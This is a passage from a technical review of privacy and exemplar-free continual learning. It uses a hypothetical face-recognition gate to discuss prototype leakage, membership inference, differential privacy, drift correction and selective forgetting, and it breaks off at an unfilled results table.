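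Tests on ordinary objects, by contrast, suggest that prototypes leak little. In *Federated Continual Novel Class Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) study *federated learning*, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They tried to rebuild images from prototypes by adjusting an image until its features matched, and recovered almost nothing recognisable on three datasets. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) reports a similar test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, in which the rebuilt images were shapeless and noisy.

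These failures are real evidence for a class like "chair", where the prototype averages hundreds of different chairs, but weak evidence for faces. Wang and colleagues made their prototypes by clustering unlabelled images with a network that hadn't yet learned the new classes, so a single prototype often mixed several classes. As described, both attacks also searched pixel by pixel, without an image prior or a trained decoder. Wang and colleagues correctly argue that pooling and similar steps inside a network destroy information irreversibly, but face networks commonly contain such steps too, and attackers have still reconstructed faces from their vectors.

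### Generated and inverted images

A system that keeps a generator of past images instead of the images themselves can still leak them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, can reproduce training samples when someone repeatedly generates images with them. Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* that using a generative model increases the chance of memorising sensitive data.

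Some methods store no generator either. Before each new task, they invert the current network to produce artificial images of the old classes and rehearse on those. Smith and colleagues remark that inverting images from a trained model "can also violate the same data-privacy concerns" as storing them. They give this as a reason to avoid rehearsal altogether but do not measure the leak. Their reasoning is still sound. If the company can produce a usable picture of Anna from the weights, so can anyone who copies the weights, even if the company deletes its inverted pictures after each training session.

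### Condensed images

*Dataset condensation* replaces a large dataset with a few artificial images, chosen so that a model trained on them does almost as well as one trained on the full dataset. In 2022 Dong, Zhao and Lyu claimed that condensation also greatly improves privacy, and their paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the evidence did not support the privacy claim.

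The evidence came from membership inference, an attack that guesses which images in a set belonged to the original dataset. The attack's *advantage* is twice the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50%, so random guessing scores 0% and perfect guessing 100%. Dong and colleagues reported an advantage of 1.06% against condensed images and 92.8% against a random 1% sample of the real images. But the first figure covered all the images, while the second covered only the sampled images and an equal number of others. When Carlini and colleagues tested the random sample on all the images, the advantage was 1.6%. The margin of error on the figure for condensed images was 1.20 points, so condensation had shown no significant benefit over random sampling.

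The 92.8% describes the risk to the people whose pictures the operator keeps. The average risk across all the images can be low even when this risk is high, because most of the images play no part in training the final model. Carlini and colleagues built a worst case to show the same thing about condensation. They took one dataset with a single image in a certain class and another with two, condensed both many times, and trained models on the results. The attacker could tell which dataset a model came from 100% of the time. Carla, with her single photograph, is in a similar position.

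The original paper also offered a mathematical argument, for the special case of linear features. There, condensation starts from $m$ images $s'_j$ and shifts them all so that their mean matches the mean of the $n$ real images $x_j$:

$$s_i = s'_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j.$$

If the starting images are a random sample of the real ones, the two means are already nearly equal, so the "condensed" images are almost unchanged photographs.

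### Feature-correlation matrices

Other methods keep a matrix that sums up how the features vary together over all past examples, and use it to update a classifier without those examples. If $f(x)$ is a column of features, the matrix is

$$G = \sum_x f(x)\, f(x)^\top.$$

Storing the inverse instead, as some methods do, is no safer, because anyone can invert it back.

With a single example, the matrix reveals the features up to their sign. If $G$ has the rows (4, 6) and (6, 9), the features are (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and many networks produce only non-negative features, which determines the sign. With more examples, the matrix no longer determines the features. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same matrix as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A matrix that covers a whole department therefore hides individual vectors much better than a list of prototypes does.

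The matrix can still reveal whether a particular photograph was used in training. Suppose it summarizes 2,000 photographs with 5,000 features each. Their vectors can fill only part of the 5,000-dimensional space, and the matrix shows which part. A photograph from the training set always falls inside that part, and a new one almost never will. Someone who has the network and one of Anna's pictures can therefore check whether that exact picture was in January's set.

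### Comparing two versions

An old copy of the network leaks in the same ways as the current one, and the two together can reveal more than either alone. Learning without Forgetting and EWC both rely on an old copy, and commercial operators often keep earlier versions for audits or to undo a bad update, as *TRACE* (2026) points out.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a count to illustrate the basic problem. Say a clinic reports 41 patients with a disease, deletes Ben's record at his request, and then reports 40. Anyone who sees both numbers and knows about the request learns that Ben has the disease. Even perfect deletion doesn't prevent the leak, because the second number is what the clinic would have reported if it had never held his record.

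The same subtraction works on a prototype. If Anna withdraws one of twenty photographs, and $p$ and $p'$ are her prototypes before and after, then

$$20\,p - 19\,p' = f(x_{\text{withdrawn}}).$$

Subtracting the correlation matrix after the deletion from the one before it leaves $f(x) f(x)^\top$, which reveals the deleted example's features up to their sign. In both cases, the deletion request exposes a vector that was hidden in the average or the sum.

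Subtracting network weights isolates the deleted data less cleanly, but *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) uses the same idea in two attacks, one that recovers the features of the removed data and one that infers their label. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) rebuilds deleted images from simple models that the operator had fully retrained, including a linear classifier on 4,096 random features of small photographs. Approximate unlearning makes the weight difference less clear when it also trains on the retain set. *WARP* (2025) reports that directly inverting the weight change then works poorly, but that reconstructions improve once the attacker filters out directions that the retained data explain. *TRACE* applies the idea to language models and searches for the deleted text word by word.

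If the company deleted every older version whenever it honoured a request, it would lose the saved states that some exact deletions depend on. Keeping the older versions offline, away from the gate's computer, is probably the better compromise, though it doesn't protect against people who copied the earlier model while it was in use.

### Differential privacy over a sequence of tasks

Adding random noise during training can limit all these leaks. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ by one record. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-*differentially private* if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

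$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model. It applies this limit to every record in advance, so the operator doesn't need to know who will object later, whereas certified unlearning applies a similar limit only after a deletion request. The differential privacy guarantee also holds under any further computation on the trained model, so a better inversion attack can't weaken it.

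Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, adapt this to training without stored examples. Their simpler method leaves a pre-trained network unchanged and keeps one sum $s_c$ per class. For each task it scales every feature vector to length 1, adds the vectors up and includes noise:

$$s_c \leftarrow s_c + \sum_{x \in c} \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert} + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

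At test time the classifier picks the class whose sum points in the direction closest to the new image's features. One photograph can change a sum by a vector of length at most 1. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ has to be about 3.7, so over the network's 768 features the noise vector has length about 100. This noise hides the contribution of Carla's single photograph, but the sum of five hundred photographs whose features point in similar directions has a length of several hundred and remains usable.

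If each record appears in only one task, the whole series of models satisfies the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as a single task. If someone's records appear in several tasks, the privacy losses add up. By the simplest bound, ten tasks at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of $\varepsilon = 10$. In principle the guarantee covers only what the operator releases, but a thief could also take whatever the operator has stored. Tobaben and colleagues therefore carry only differentially private information from one task to the next, which rules out the replay buffers used in several earlier methods.

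### The list of labels

Even when a classifier's weights are well protected, the list of labels it can output can leak information about its training data. Tobaben and colleagues give a medical example. One dataset contains patients labelled "Healthy" and "Type 1". A second has one more patient, the only one labelled "Type 2". If the operator takes the list of labels from the data, an attacker who knows about that patient can tell from the list alone which dataset the operator used. In the definition above, let $S$ be all results whose list includes "Type 2". The probability of $S$ is 1 with the patient and 0 without, so the inequality requires $\delta = 1$, which gives no protection.

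This matters more in continual learning, where the list keeps changing. Anyone who follows the list at the gate can spot each new employee, and can tell that Anna has left when her name disappears in September.

Tobaben and colleagues offer two remedies. The first releases a label only if the number of examples in its class, plus random noise, exceeds a threshold. This conceals rare classes by dropping them. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the procedure discards a class of fewer than 13 examples at least 99% of the time. The second remedy uses a public list of labels that doesn't depend on the data, such as an international catalogue of diseases, and discards or relabels any record whose label isn't on the list. Accuracy is usually only slightly lower with a list a thousand times longer than necessary than with one of the right length. The company could use every possible badge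 number as a label and keep the names in a separate file.

### What the protection costs

Tobaben and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. They split each dataset into ten tasks and did not tell the model which task an image came from. Besides the class sums, they tested a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each task and adds noise to the training steps.

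| Accuracy after ten tasks (%) | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, class sums | 79.0 | 78.9 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100, extra weights per task | 79.4 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-R, class sums | 56.3 | 46.2 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-R, extra weights per task | 74.3 | 64.9 | 33.2 |

On CIFAR-100, adding noise for privacy reduces performance only slightly. The extra-weights method even does better with noise at $\varepsilon = 8$, because without noise its separate models can be overconfident about classes they weren't trained on, and its results vary widely between runs. The noise does much more damage on ImageNet-R, where performance drops severely, because the images differ more from the photographs used in pre-training and each class has between 41 and 334 training images instead of 500.

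How labels are handled also affects these figures. For the table, the class-sum method updated every label in every task, so it added noise to each sum ten times. The first remedy adds noise to a class's sum only in tasks where its label appears, which raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 78.4%. This gain depends on all of a class's examples arriving in the same task. When Tobaben and colleagues spread half of the classes evenly over the ten tasks, many fell below the threshold and accuracy dropped to 44.2%, while the public list still gave 73.2%.

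None of this solves the gate's problem, because the guarantee covers one photograph and Anna has a hundred. Treating all her photographs as one record could protect her, but a guarantee strong enough to do so would also keep the gate from recognizing her. If there are 1,000 badge numbers, a network that never trained on Anna might pick hers about once in 1,000 attempts. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a network that did train on her may then pick it at most 2.7 times in 1,000. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is above 100%, so the gate could work, but the bound would no longer restrict what its answers reveal about her. Differential privacy works much better for a disease classifier, where many patients share each label, than for a classifier that has to identify individuals.

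### How well the attacks work in practice

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that published attacks look more dangerous than they are. Suppose Alice finds that a record matching her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode was in some training set. Unless the set covers the whole population, the record may belong to somebody else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If several matching records list different incomes, Alice doesn't learn Neil's income either. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review in which no membership attack managed to make reliable inferences with a reasonable amount of computation against a model that was both competitively accurate and not overfitted.

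He is equally sceptical about reconstruction. An attacker can't test every possible image for membership, because even 64 bits of unknown information make an exhaustive search impractical. Some attacks work backwards from gradients, the slopes that training follows, but outsiders can normally access those only in federated learning. An attacker who produces a convincing face also has no sure way to tell whether it was in the training data. Researchers score attacks on unlearning by comparing the result with the deleted record, which a real attacker would not have.

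These are good reasons to doubt that a thief could recover a particular chest X-ray from a hospital's classifier, but they are weaker for the gate, where the labels identify people. Neil could hardly deny being in the training data if his name were on the list, and Domingo-Ferrer himself cites successful reconstructions from face recognition models. Old copies also weaken his point about gradients. After one step of plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is the gradient times a known step size, so an outsider with two saved versions can estimate the gradient, although many steps between them would make the estimate less exact. The clustering attack on transfer-learned models partly answers his objection that attackers can't recognise their own successes.

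He concludes that defences that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. He puts the loss at ten percentage points or more for meaningful privacy settings, which matches the ImageNet-R results but not those for CIFAR-100. An attack's average success is a poor basis for deciding whether to use these defences. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack that looks barely better than guessing over a whole dataset may still identify every member of a recognisable tenth of it.

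## Learning new classes without stored examples

The only material June's training can use is the same material that can leak information about the accounts staff. The gate receives only a face as input, and exemplar-free methods fall furthest behind in this setting. Researchers score such a network by its accuracy on all classes after the last task.

### Distillation and weight penalties

Learning without Forgetting and EWC both keep a copy of the old network, and EWC also keeps its importance scores. Smith and colleagues tested whether the two methods work better together. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a network from random weights. Accuracy was 8.6% with plain training, 7.7% with EWC, 25.2% with distillation (the method used in Learning without Forgetting), and 22.7% with distillation and EWC together. Training on all the data at once gave 56.2%.

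Even these modest results depended on a change to the classifier. In a standard classifier, the probabilities of all classes must add up to 100%, so training on photographs of Tom lowers Anna's score, and there are no photographs of Anna to raise it again. Smith and colleagues gave each class a separate yes-or-no score. With the standard classifier, distillation plus EWC reached only 7.3%.

Adding EWC reduced forgetting. When the network was told the task, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 7.8 points with EWC and 27.2 points with distillation alone. But the network with EWC learned new classes less well, which lowered overall accuracy more than the reduced forgetting raised it. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet reversed the order. Distillation alone then reached 26.6%, distillation with EWC 31.1%, and distillation with an equal penalty on all weights 35.6%.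 A pre-trained network already has useful features, so holding its weights in place does less harm. The equal penalty can also protect those features from the first task onwards, while EWC has no importance scores until the first task is over.

Smith and colleagues also report that their distillation method scored 34.4% with pre-training, compared with 24.0% for simple rehearsal with 2,000 stored images. This comparison overstates their method's advantage because the rehearsal network started from random weights. Without pre-training, distillation scored 24.6%, about the same as simple rehearsal but far below the better rehearsal methods.

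### Images synthesised from the old network

Distillation on sales photographs preserves the old network's behaviour only on those photographs. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, use January's network to produce substitutes for the missing accounts photographs. Before June's training, they train a small image generator against the frozen network, using no data. The generator must produce pictures that the network classifies confidently and that spread evenly over the old classes. Neighbouring pixels must be similar, as in natural images. The pictures must also match the averages and variances that the network's normalisation layers recorded during January's training. The company discards the generator after each task and stores only the network.

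Earlier attempts to rehearse on synthetic pictures of old classes barely helped, and *Always Be Dreaming* attributes the failure to a shortcut. When every accounts picture is synthetic and every sales picture is real, the network can tell the departments apart by telling synthetic from real. When Anna from accounts arrives at the gate, the network then classifies her as sales because her image is real. Measurements supported this explanation, since the features of real old-class images were closer to those of real new-class images than to those of synthetic old-class images.

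The remedy splits the training so that the shortcut no longer helps. The network learns to tell the new classes apart using only real pictures. Distillation keeps its features stable, especially those the old classifier relied on. Only the final layer learns to separate old classes from new ones. This step cannot change the features, so it cannot train them to detect synthetic pictures.

On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, this raised accuracy from 10.9% for the best earlier method of this kind to 33.7%. BiC, a rehearsal method with 2,000 stored images, reached 45.9% under the same protocol. Accuracy fell for both methods as the number of tasks grew, but it fell more with the synthetic images, from 43.9% with five tasks to 20.0% with twenty, compared with a fall from 53.7% to 37.5% for BiC.

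### Prototypes with added noise

PASS++, the method of Zhu and colleagues, rehearses on invented features instead of invented pictures. The company stores one prototype $p_c$ per class and a single number $r$, which measures how widely the features of a class typically spread around their average. During June's training, the method generates features for each old class by adding random noise to its prototype:

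$$\tilde z = p_c + r\,e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The classifier trains on these invented features alongside the real features of the sales staff. Most of the invented features fall close to the prototype, so they give the classifier little information about the boundary between Anna and her nearest lookalike in sales. PASS++ therefore adds harder examples, each a mixture of 70% old prototype and 30% nearest new feature. If Anna's prototype is (2, 1) and the closest sales photograph has features (1, 3), the mixture is (1.7, 1.6), and the classifier must still label it "Anna".

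PASS++ also rotates every new photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the rotated versions as extra classes, which forces the network to learn more varied features. At test time it averages the network's scores over all four orientations. Distillation limits how much the features change.

Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first task and the rest in ten steps. Distillation alone scored 8.5%. Adding noisy prototypes raised the score to 39.8%, rotated classes to 49.0%, the harder mixtures to 55.3%, and averaging over orientations to 57.7%. The rehearsal method DER, which stored 15 images per class, scored 57.4%.

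The method's main weakness is that Anna's prototype records where her photographs lay in the feature space in January. If training in June changes the feature extractor, the same photographs will map to different positions, and the prototype will be out of date.

### Correcting prototypes as the features drift

With Anna's photographs, the company could simply recompute her prototype. Without them, it has to estimate how far the prototype should move. Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, do this with altered photographs of other people. After June's training, they take the 100 sales photographs whose features in January's network lie closest to Anna's prototype. They then change the pixels of each one in three steps that bring its features closer still:

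$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}, \qquad L = \lVert f_{\text{old}}(x) - p_c \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They keep the pictures that January's network now assigns to Anna, about 59 in 100 in their tests on CIFAR-100. To a person, such a picture might still look like Tom with some noise on top. Both networks then process this set $X_c$, and the average change in its features becomes the correction:

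$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \bigl(f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\bigr), \qquad p_c \leftarrow p_c + \Delta_c.$$

Suppose Anna's prototype is (2, 1) and two altered pictures remain. One moves from (1.9, 1.1) to (2.4, 0.7) and the other from (2.1, 0.9) to (2.8, 0.5). The average shift is (0.6, −0.4), so her new prototype is (2.6, 0.6).

The estimate is good only if a picture that resembles Anna in the old network's features also resembles her in the new network's. Distillation makes this more likely by keeping the networks similar. Goswami and colleagues compared their estimates with the true drift and found an average cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) of about 0.9 at first, falling to 0.7 in later tasks. On CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks, the correction raised accuracy from 41.3% to 46.5% with about 3% more computation. It also beat recomputing the prototypes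 from 20 real images per class, but the network wasn't trained on those images, so this result doesn't compare the correction with rehearsal.

The method needs a clear end to each task and plenty of new data. If Carla is the only person who joins in a given month, her photographs offer few good starting points for imitating everyone else.

Honda, in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2026), uses altered images during training as well as after it. For each old class, the method selects 200 new images that lie near the class's prototype and records only their index numbers and settings such as the crop. At each training step, it alters some of these images towards the old prototypes and trains the new network to match the old network's outputs on them. This addresses the main weakness of Learning without Forgetting, because distillation now covers the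 region of feature space where the old classes lie. The method also keeps a covariance matrix for each class, describing the shape of its feature cloud, and corrects the matrix for drift after each task.

On the same ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Honda's method reached 57.9% accuracy, against 52.6% for Honda's own run of the Goswami correction. On ImageNet-Subset, which has 100 classes of larger photographs, replay helped only when the selected pictures were altered. Accuracy was 60.5% without replay, 58.9% with unaltered pictures and 62.9% with altered ones. Honda's method took 31 hours to train on that dataset, compared with 13.5 for the Goswami method. The covariance matrices take up about 94 MB, which Honda compresses to 3 MB with almost no loss of accuracy, but they hold more information about each person than a prototype does.

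### Frozen pre-trained networks

The company can avoid most of the drift by starting with a frozen network that someone else trained on a large collection of images. Each task then trains only a classifier and a small addition to the network. One such addition is a *low-rank adapter*, which replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 384 × 384 and the adapter has rank 4, training adjusts 3,072 numbers and leaves the 147,456 in $W$ unchanged. Another is a *prompt*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, and a prompt is one or more learned vectors added to this sequence.

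A popular method called L2P stores a pool of prompts and picks the best match for each image. In theory, images from different tasks would use different prompts, so training on a new task would leave the earlier tasks' prompts alone. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) found in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* that this hardly happens. On a scale where 100 means that every test image gets the same prompt, L2P scored 96.9 on CIFAR-100, and CODA, a method that learns to weight its prompts, scored 99.75. Removing prompt selection from L2P changed its accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, about as much as accuracy varies between runs. Giving CODA a selector already trained on all the tasks lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 79.8%.

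They then tested a single prompt of 768 numbers with no selection. It averaged 69.4% over nine datasets, compared with 65.8% for L2P, which trains 46,000 numbers, and 69.3% for a more elaborate method that trains 384,000. They argue that a small addition cannot change the network enough to cause much forgetting. On CIFAR-100, training anywhere from about 190 to 19,000 numbers worked well. Older defences still help a little. EWC, for example, raised the single prompt's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.0% to 75.3%.

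Most of the accuracy comes from the frozen network. A linear classifier on its features, with no prompt or adapter, scored 83.1% on CIFAR-100. The approach is weakest when different tasks contain similar classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the single prompt scored 78.7%, while choosing the nearest prototype scored 85.1%. Thede and colleagues attribute this to the trained classifier, which learns each task separately and gives confident answers to similar classes from other tasks. The gate could easily have the same problem, since all its classes are faces.

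### Random features and the reply

If a frozen network does so well, continual training may add little. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) with RanDumb, a method that learns no features. It multiplies the raw pixels by fixed random numbers and takes sines and cosines of the results to get about 25,000 features. From these it computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and it assigns a new image to the class with the nearest mean. It sees each training image once and stores none.

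RanDumb scored 28.6% on CIFAR-100. The best competing method that also stored no examples and used each image only once scored 26.5%, and a rehearsal method that stored 5,000 images scored 24.8%. Smith and colleagues got 24.6% from distillation, even though their network could go over each task's images many times.

This result damages the case for plain distillation and for methods that see the data only once, whose learned features were worse than random ones, but not for every method above. RanDumb's means and covariance are the same however the data arrive, so its 28.6% is also a baseline for ten-task tests, where *Always Be Dreaming* reached 33.7% and Honda 57.9%. Prabhu and colleagues limit their claim about random features to single-pass training and small buffers.

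They also tested pre-trained networks on classes that arrive one at a time. On CIFAR-100, L2P and CODA scored below 3%, while a method using class means and a covariance matrix on frozen features scored 84.5%. This is probably because prompt methods like L2P and CODA usually compare only the current task's classes during training, so a task with one class gives them nothing to compare. A gate that enrols new staff one at a time would have the same problem with these methods.

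Thede and colleagues defend continued training against earlier papers which claimed that adapting a pre-trained network to the first task is enough. They do not address RanDumb by name. On ImageNet-R, a set of five prompts trained on every task scored 72.1%, while two methods that adapt only to the first task scored 69.8% and 54.3%. They concede that those papers are right about the bird dataset and one other. Each task in Thede and colleagues' experiments contained many classes, so their results are compatible with the collapse that Prabhu and colleagues saw.

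### The gap to rehearsal

Accuracies from different papers are a poor guide to this gap, because training details matter so much. On ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks, Learning without Forgetting scored 26.1% in the experiments of Goswami and colleagues and 49.2% in Honda's. Zhu and colleagues ran PASS++ and strong rehearsal methods under the same protocol:

| Final accuracy (%) | PASS++ | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
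| CIFAR-100, half the classes first, then five tasks | 59.9 | 61.1 (DER) |
| CIFAR-100, five equal tasks | 52.2 | 54.8 (DER) |
| ImageNet-Subset, half the classes first, then five tasks | 63.7 | 62.2 (DER) |
| ImageNet-Subset, five equal tasks | 48.8 | 65.9 (DER) |
| CIFAR-100, ten equal tasks, pre-trained network | 72.1 | 76.5 (TPL) |

On ImageNet-Subset, PASS++ appears to match rehearsal when the first task contains half the classes, but it trails by 17 points when all tasks are the same size. Part of that gap may come from DER's design, which adds a new feature extractor for each task. Even with a large first task, rehearsal can do better than the table suggests. DNE, a newer rehearsal method, averaged 74.9% over all stages of the CIFAR-100 test with 20 stored images per class, compared with 69.1% for PASS++.

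A large first task helps exemplar-free methods. If it holds half the classes, the network learns good features from all of them at once and hardly needs to change afterwards, and those classes also make up half of the final test. Suppose a network gets 80% right on its first task and 40% on everything later. Its final accuracy is 60% if the first task holds 50 of 100 classes, but only 44% if it holds ten. In Honda's tests on CIFAR-100, FeCAM, which freezes the network after the first task, scored 62.4% when the first task held half the classes and 37.8% with ten equal tasks. Honda's method, which keeps training the network, fell from 63.7% to 57.9%.

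A method can also score well overall but poorly on new classes. SSRE, another exemplar-free method, came within three points of PASS++ overall on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, but it scored 44.3% on the last five classes, compared with 78.8% for PASS++.

Pre-training can inflate the results because the network may already have been trained on the "new" classes. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 389 overlap with classes in CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues used a network pre-trained only on the other 611, so the last row of the table is a fairer test than most. In that test, three rehearsal methods still beat PASS++ on CIFAR-100, and TPL also beat it on Tiny-ImageNet, by two to three points.

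Honda's 2026 results are the most recent, but they include no rehearsal method. They fall 21 to 23 points short of training on all the data together (joint training) on three datasets, each split into ten equal tasks. The gap to rehearsal is probably smaller, since rehearsal also falls short of joint training.

### Choosing a method

A company should start with a frozen pre-trained network and one prototype per class. This needs almost no training, causes no drift and works when people join one at a time. For the gate, the obvious choice is a network trained on other people's faces. If accuracy is too low and new classes arrive in groups, the company can add a single prompt or a small adapter, but should keep it only if it improves accuracy on old and new classes together.

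If no suitable pre-trained network exists, the choice depends on the first task. If that task contains most of the classes the system will ever need, training the network on it and then freezing it takes little computation and is nearly as accurate as the alternatives. When the tasks are small, the network has to keep learning, and distillation with drift correction is the better choice, with Honda's altered pictures if the company can accept the longer training. Synthetic images are worth considering mainly when the company can't store even prototypes.

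Before it deletes January's photographs, the company should split them into several smaller tasks and compare its chosen method with rehearsal on those tasks. If rehearsal performs better by more than is acceptable for the gate, the company has a documented reason to keep a buffer, and a regulator may well ask to see that documentation.

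## Tying each class to a code that can be discarded

Exemplar-free training normally protects all old classes equally, so a gate that still recognises Ben after June also recognises Anna after she leaves. Shibata and colleagues wanted the operator to choose which old classes to protect in each new round of training.

In the problem called *Learning with Selective Forgetting*, the operator lists the old classes to keep, the preservation set, before each new task. The network should learn to mislabel the remaining old classes, the deletion set. The operator may not use old examples or generative models of them, but may keep the old network and summaries such as importance scores. If the company next trains the gate in November, when it enrols the marketing department, the preservation set is everyone in accounts and sales except Anna.

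### A random pattern for each person

The preparation has to happen in January, while the company still holds the photographs. For each employee it creates one *mnemonic code*, an image of the same size as the photographs, divided into a grid of cells with a random colour in each. It then blends the code $\xi$ into every photograph $x$ of that employee:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,\xi,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a pixel in Anna's photograph has a red value of 200, the same pixel in her code has 40, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the blended pixel has a red value of 80.

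The network trains on the original and the blended photographs, all labelled "Anna". Some blends are almost pure photograph and others almost pure code, so the network also learns to label the bare code "Anna". Shibata and colleagues expect this to group her photographs around her code in the feature space. The company can then delete the photographs and keep the codes. To protect Ben in later rounds, it trains the network to keep labelling his code "Ben", which should keep his photographs near the code in the feature space.

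The network recognises ordinary photographs without the code, so nobody has to show it to the camera like a password. If the company deletes the file containing Anna's code in September, the network's weights don't change and she can still open the gate. The deletion takes effect only when the company next trains the network without her code.

A random code reveals nothing about Anna's face by itself, because the company generates it without using her photographs. A thief who also had the network could probably learn more. If training has worked as intended, running the code through the network produces features close to those of her photographs, and the thief could use these much like a stored prototype.

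### The four loss terms

In November the network minimises

$$L = L_C + L_M + L_{SF} + L_R.$$

The *classification loss* $L_C$ measures errors on the new marketing photographs. Shibata and colleagues use a version called additive margin softmax, which they found worked better than the standard loss. It subtracts a fixed margin from the correct class's score before calculating the probabilities, so the network has to score the correct class clearly above the others. The *mnemonic loss* $L_M$ measures the same kind of error on the blended photographs and ties each marketing employee to a code.

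The *selective forgetting loss* $L_{SF}$ covers the old classes. For an earlier task with $N_p$ photographs and preservation set $P$, it is

$$L_{SF} = \gamma_{SF}\,\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i:\; y_i \in P} l(\xi_{y_i}, y_i),$$

where $l$ is the error on one image, $\xi_{y_i}$ is the code of the person in photograph $i$, and the weight $\gamma_{SF}$ is 10 in the experiments. Despite its name, this term only protects. It penalises the network for mislabelling the codes of people who stay, and Anna's code does not appear in it. The sum counts each code once for every photograph its owner had, so Ben's code gets far more weight than Carla's, who had only one photograph.

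The *regularisation term* $L_R$ combines Learning without Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation, and applies both only to the preservation set. January's network gave Tom's photograph smoothed scores of 70% Anna, 22% Ben and 7% Carla. With Anna in the deletion set, the distillation target leaves her out and rescales the rest to 75% Ben and 25% Carla. The Fisher scores for elastic weight consolidation also come only from preserved classes. A second version replaces elastic weight consolidation with *memory aware synapses* (MAS), which scores each weight by how much a change in it affects the size of the network's output.

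The restricted Fisher scores are impractical here because the company doesn't know in January who will leave, so it would need a separate set of scores for each employee. The experiments used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. At four bytes per score, the sets for 100 employees would take up about 4.4 GB. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because the classes to delete were fixed in advance, by default the first 30% in each task.

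### Why an unprotected class fades

None of the four terms rewards the network for getting Anna wrong, so the method relies on catastrophic forgetting to remove her. For example, suppose the network has two weights. The loss is $50\,\theta_1^2$ on Ben's code and $50\,\theta_2^2$ on Anna's, both zero after the earlier training, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ on marketing. If the company includes both codes, the total loss is lowest at about (0.02, 0.02), where the gate still recognises Ben and Anna but the marketing loss has only fallen from 2 to 1.92. If the company leaves out Anna's code, the total loss is lowest at (0, 2), where the losses for Ben and marketing are zero and Anna's has risen to 200.

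This outcome depends on the new task needing Anna's weight. If the marketing loss were $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_3-2)^2$, training would raise the unused third weight to 2 and leave $\theta_2$ at zero. The gate would then recognise Anna just as well as before, even though the company had dropped her code.

In a small test, Shibata and colleagues trained a network on three differently shuffled versions of the MNIST digits and deleted 0, 1 and 2 from each earlier version. The network forgot all the old digits under plain training and retained all of them under ordinary elastic weight consolidation. Restricting the consolidation scores to the preserved digits helped, but not enough. With a code for each class, accuracy fell on the three deleted digits and held on the other seven. Plots of the features showed that the deleted digits scattered while the preserved ones stayed in clusters.

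### Scoring retention and forgetting together

A network can keep everything or forget everything without any selection, so Shibata and colleagues combine two measurements. $A$ is the average accuracy on preserved classes. $F$ is how far accuracy on deleted classes has dropped from its highest earlier value, averaged over tasks. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2AF}{A+F}.$$

On CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, the method reached $A = 75.33$ and $F = 84.37$, so

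$$S = \frac{2 \times 75.33 \times 84.37}{75.33 + 84.37} \approx 79.6.$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $A$ and $F$, so it is low if either one is low. Standard Learning without Forgetting had $A = 79.05$ and $F = 9.67$, which gives an $S$ of only 17.2, compared with an arithmetic mean of 44.4.

The other two datasets were CUB-200-2011, with 200 bird species split into five tasks, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models split into four. The network was given the identity of the task in all of these tests. An asterisk marks a penalty restricted to preserved classes.

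| A / F / S, in % | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
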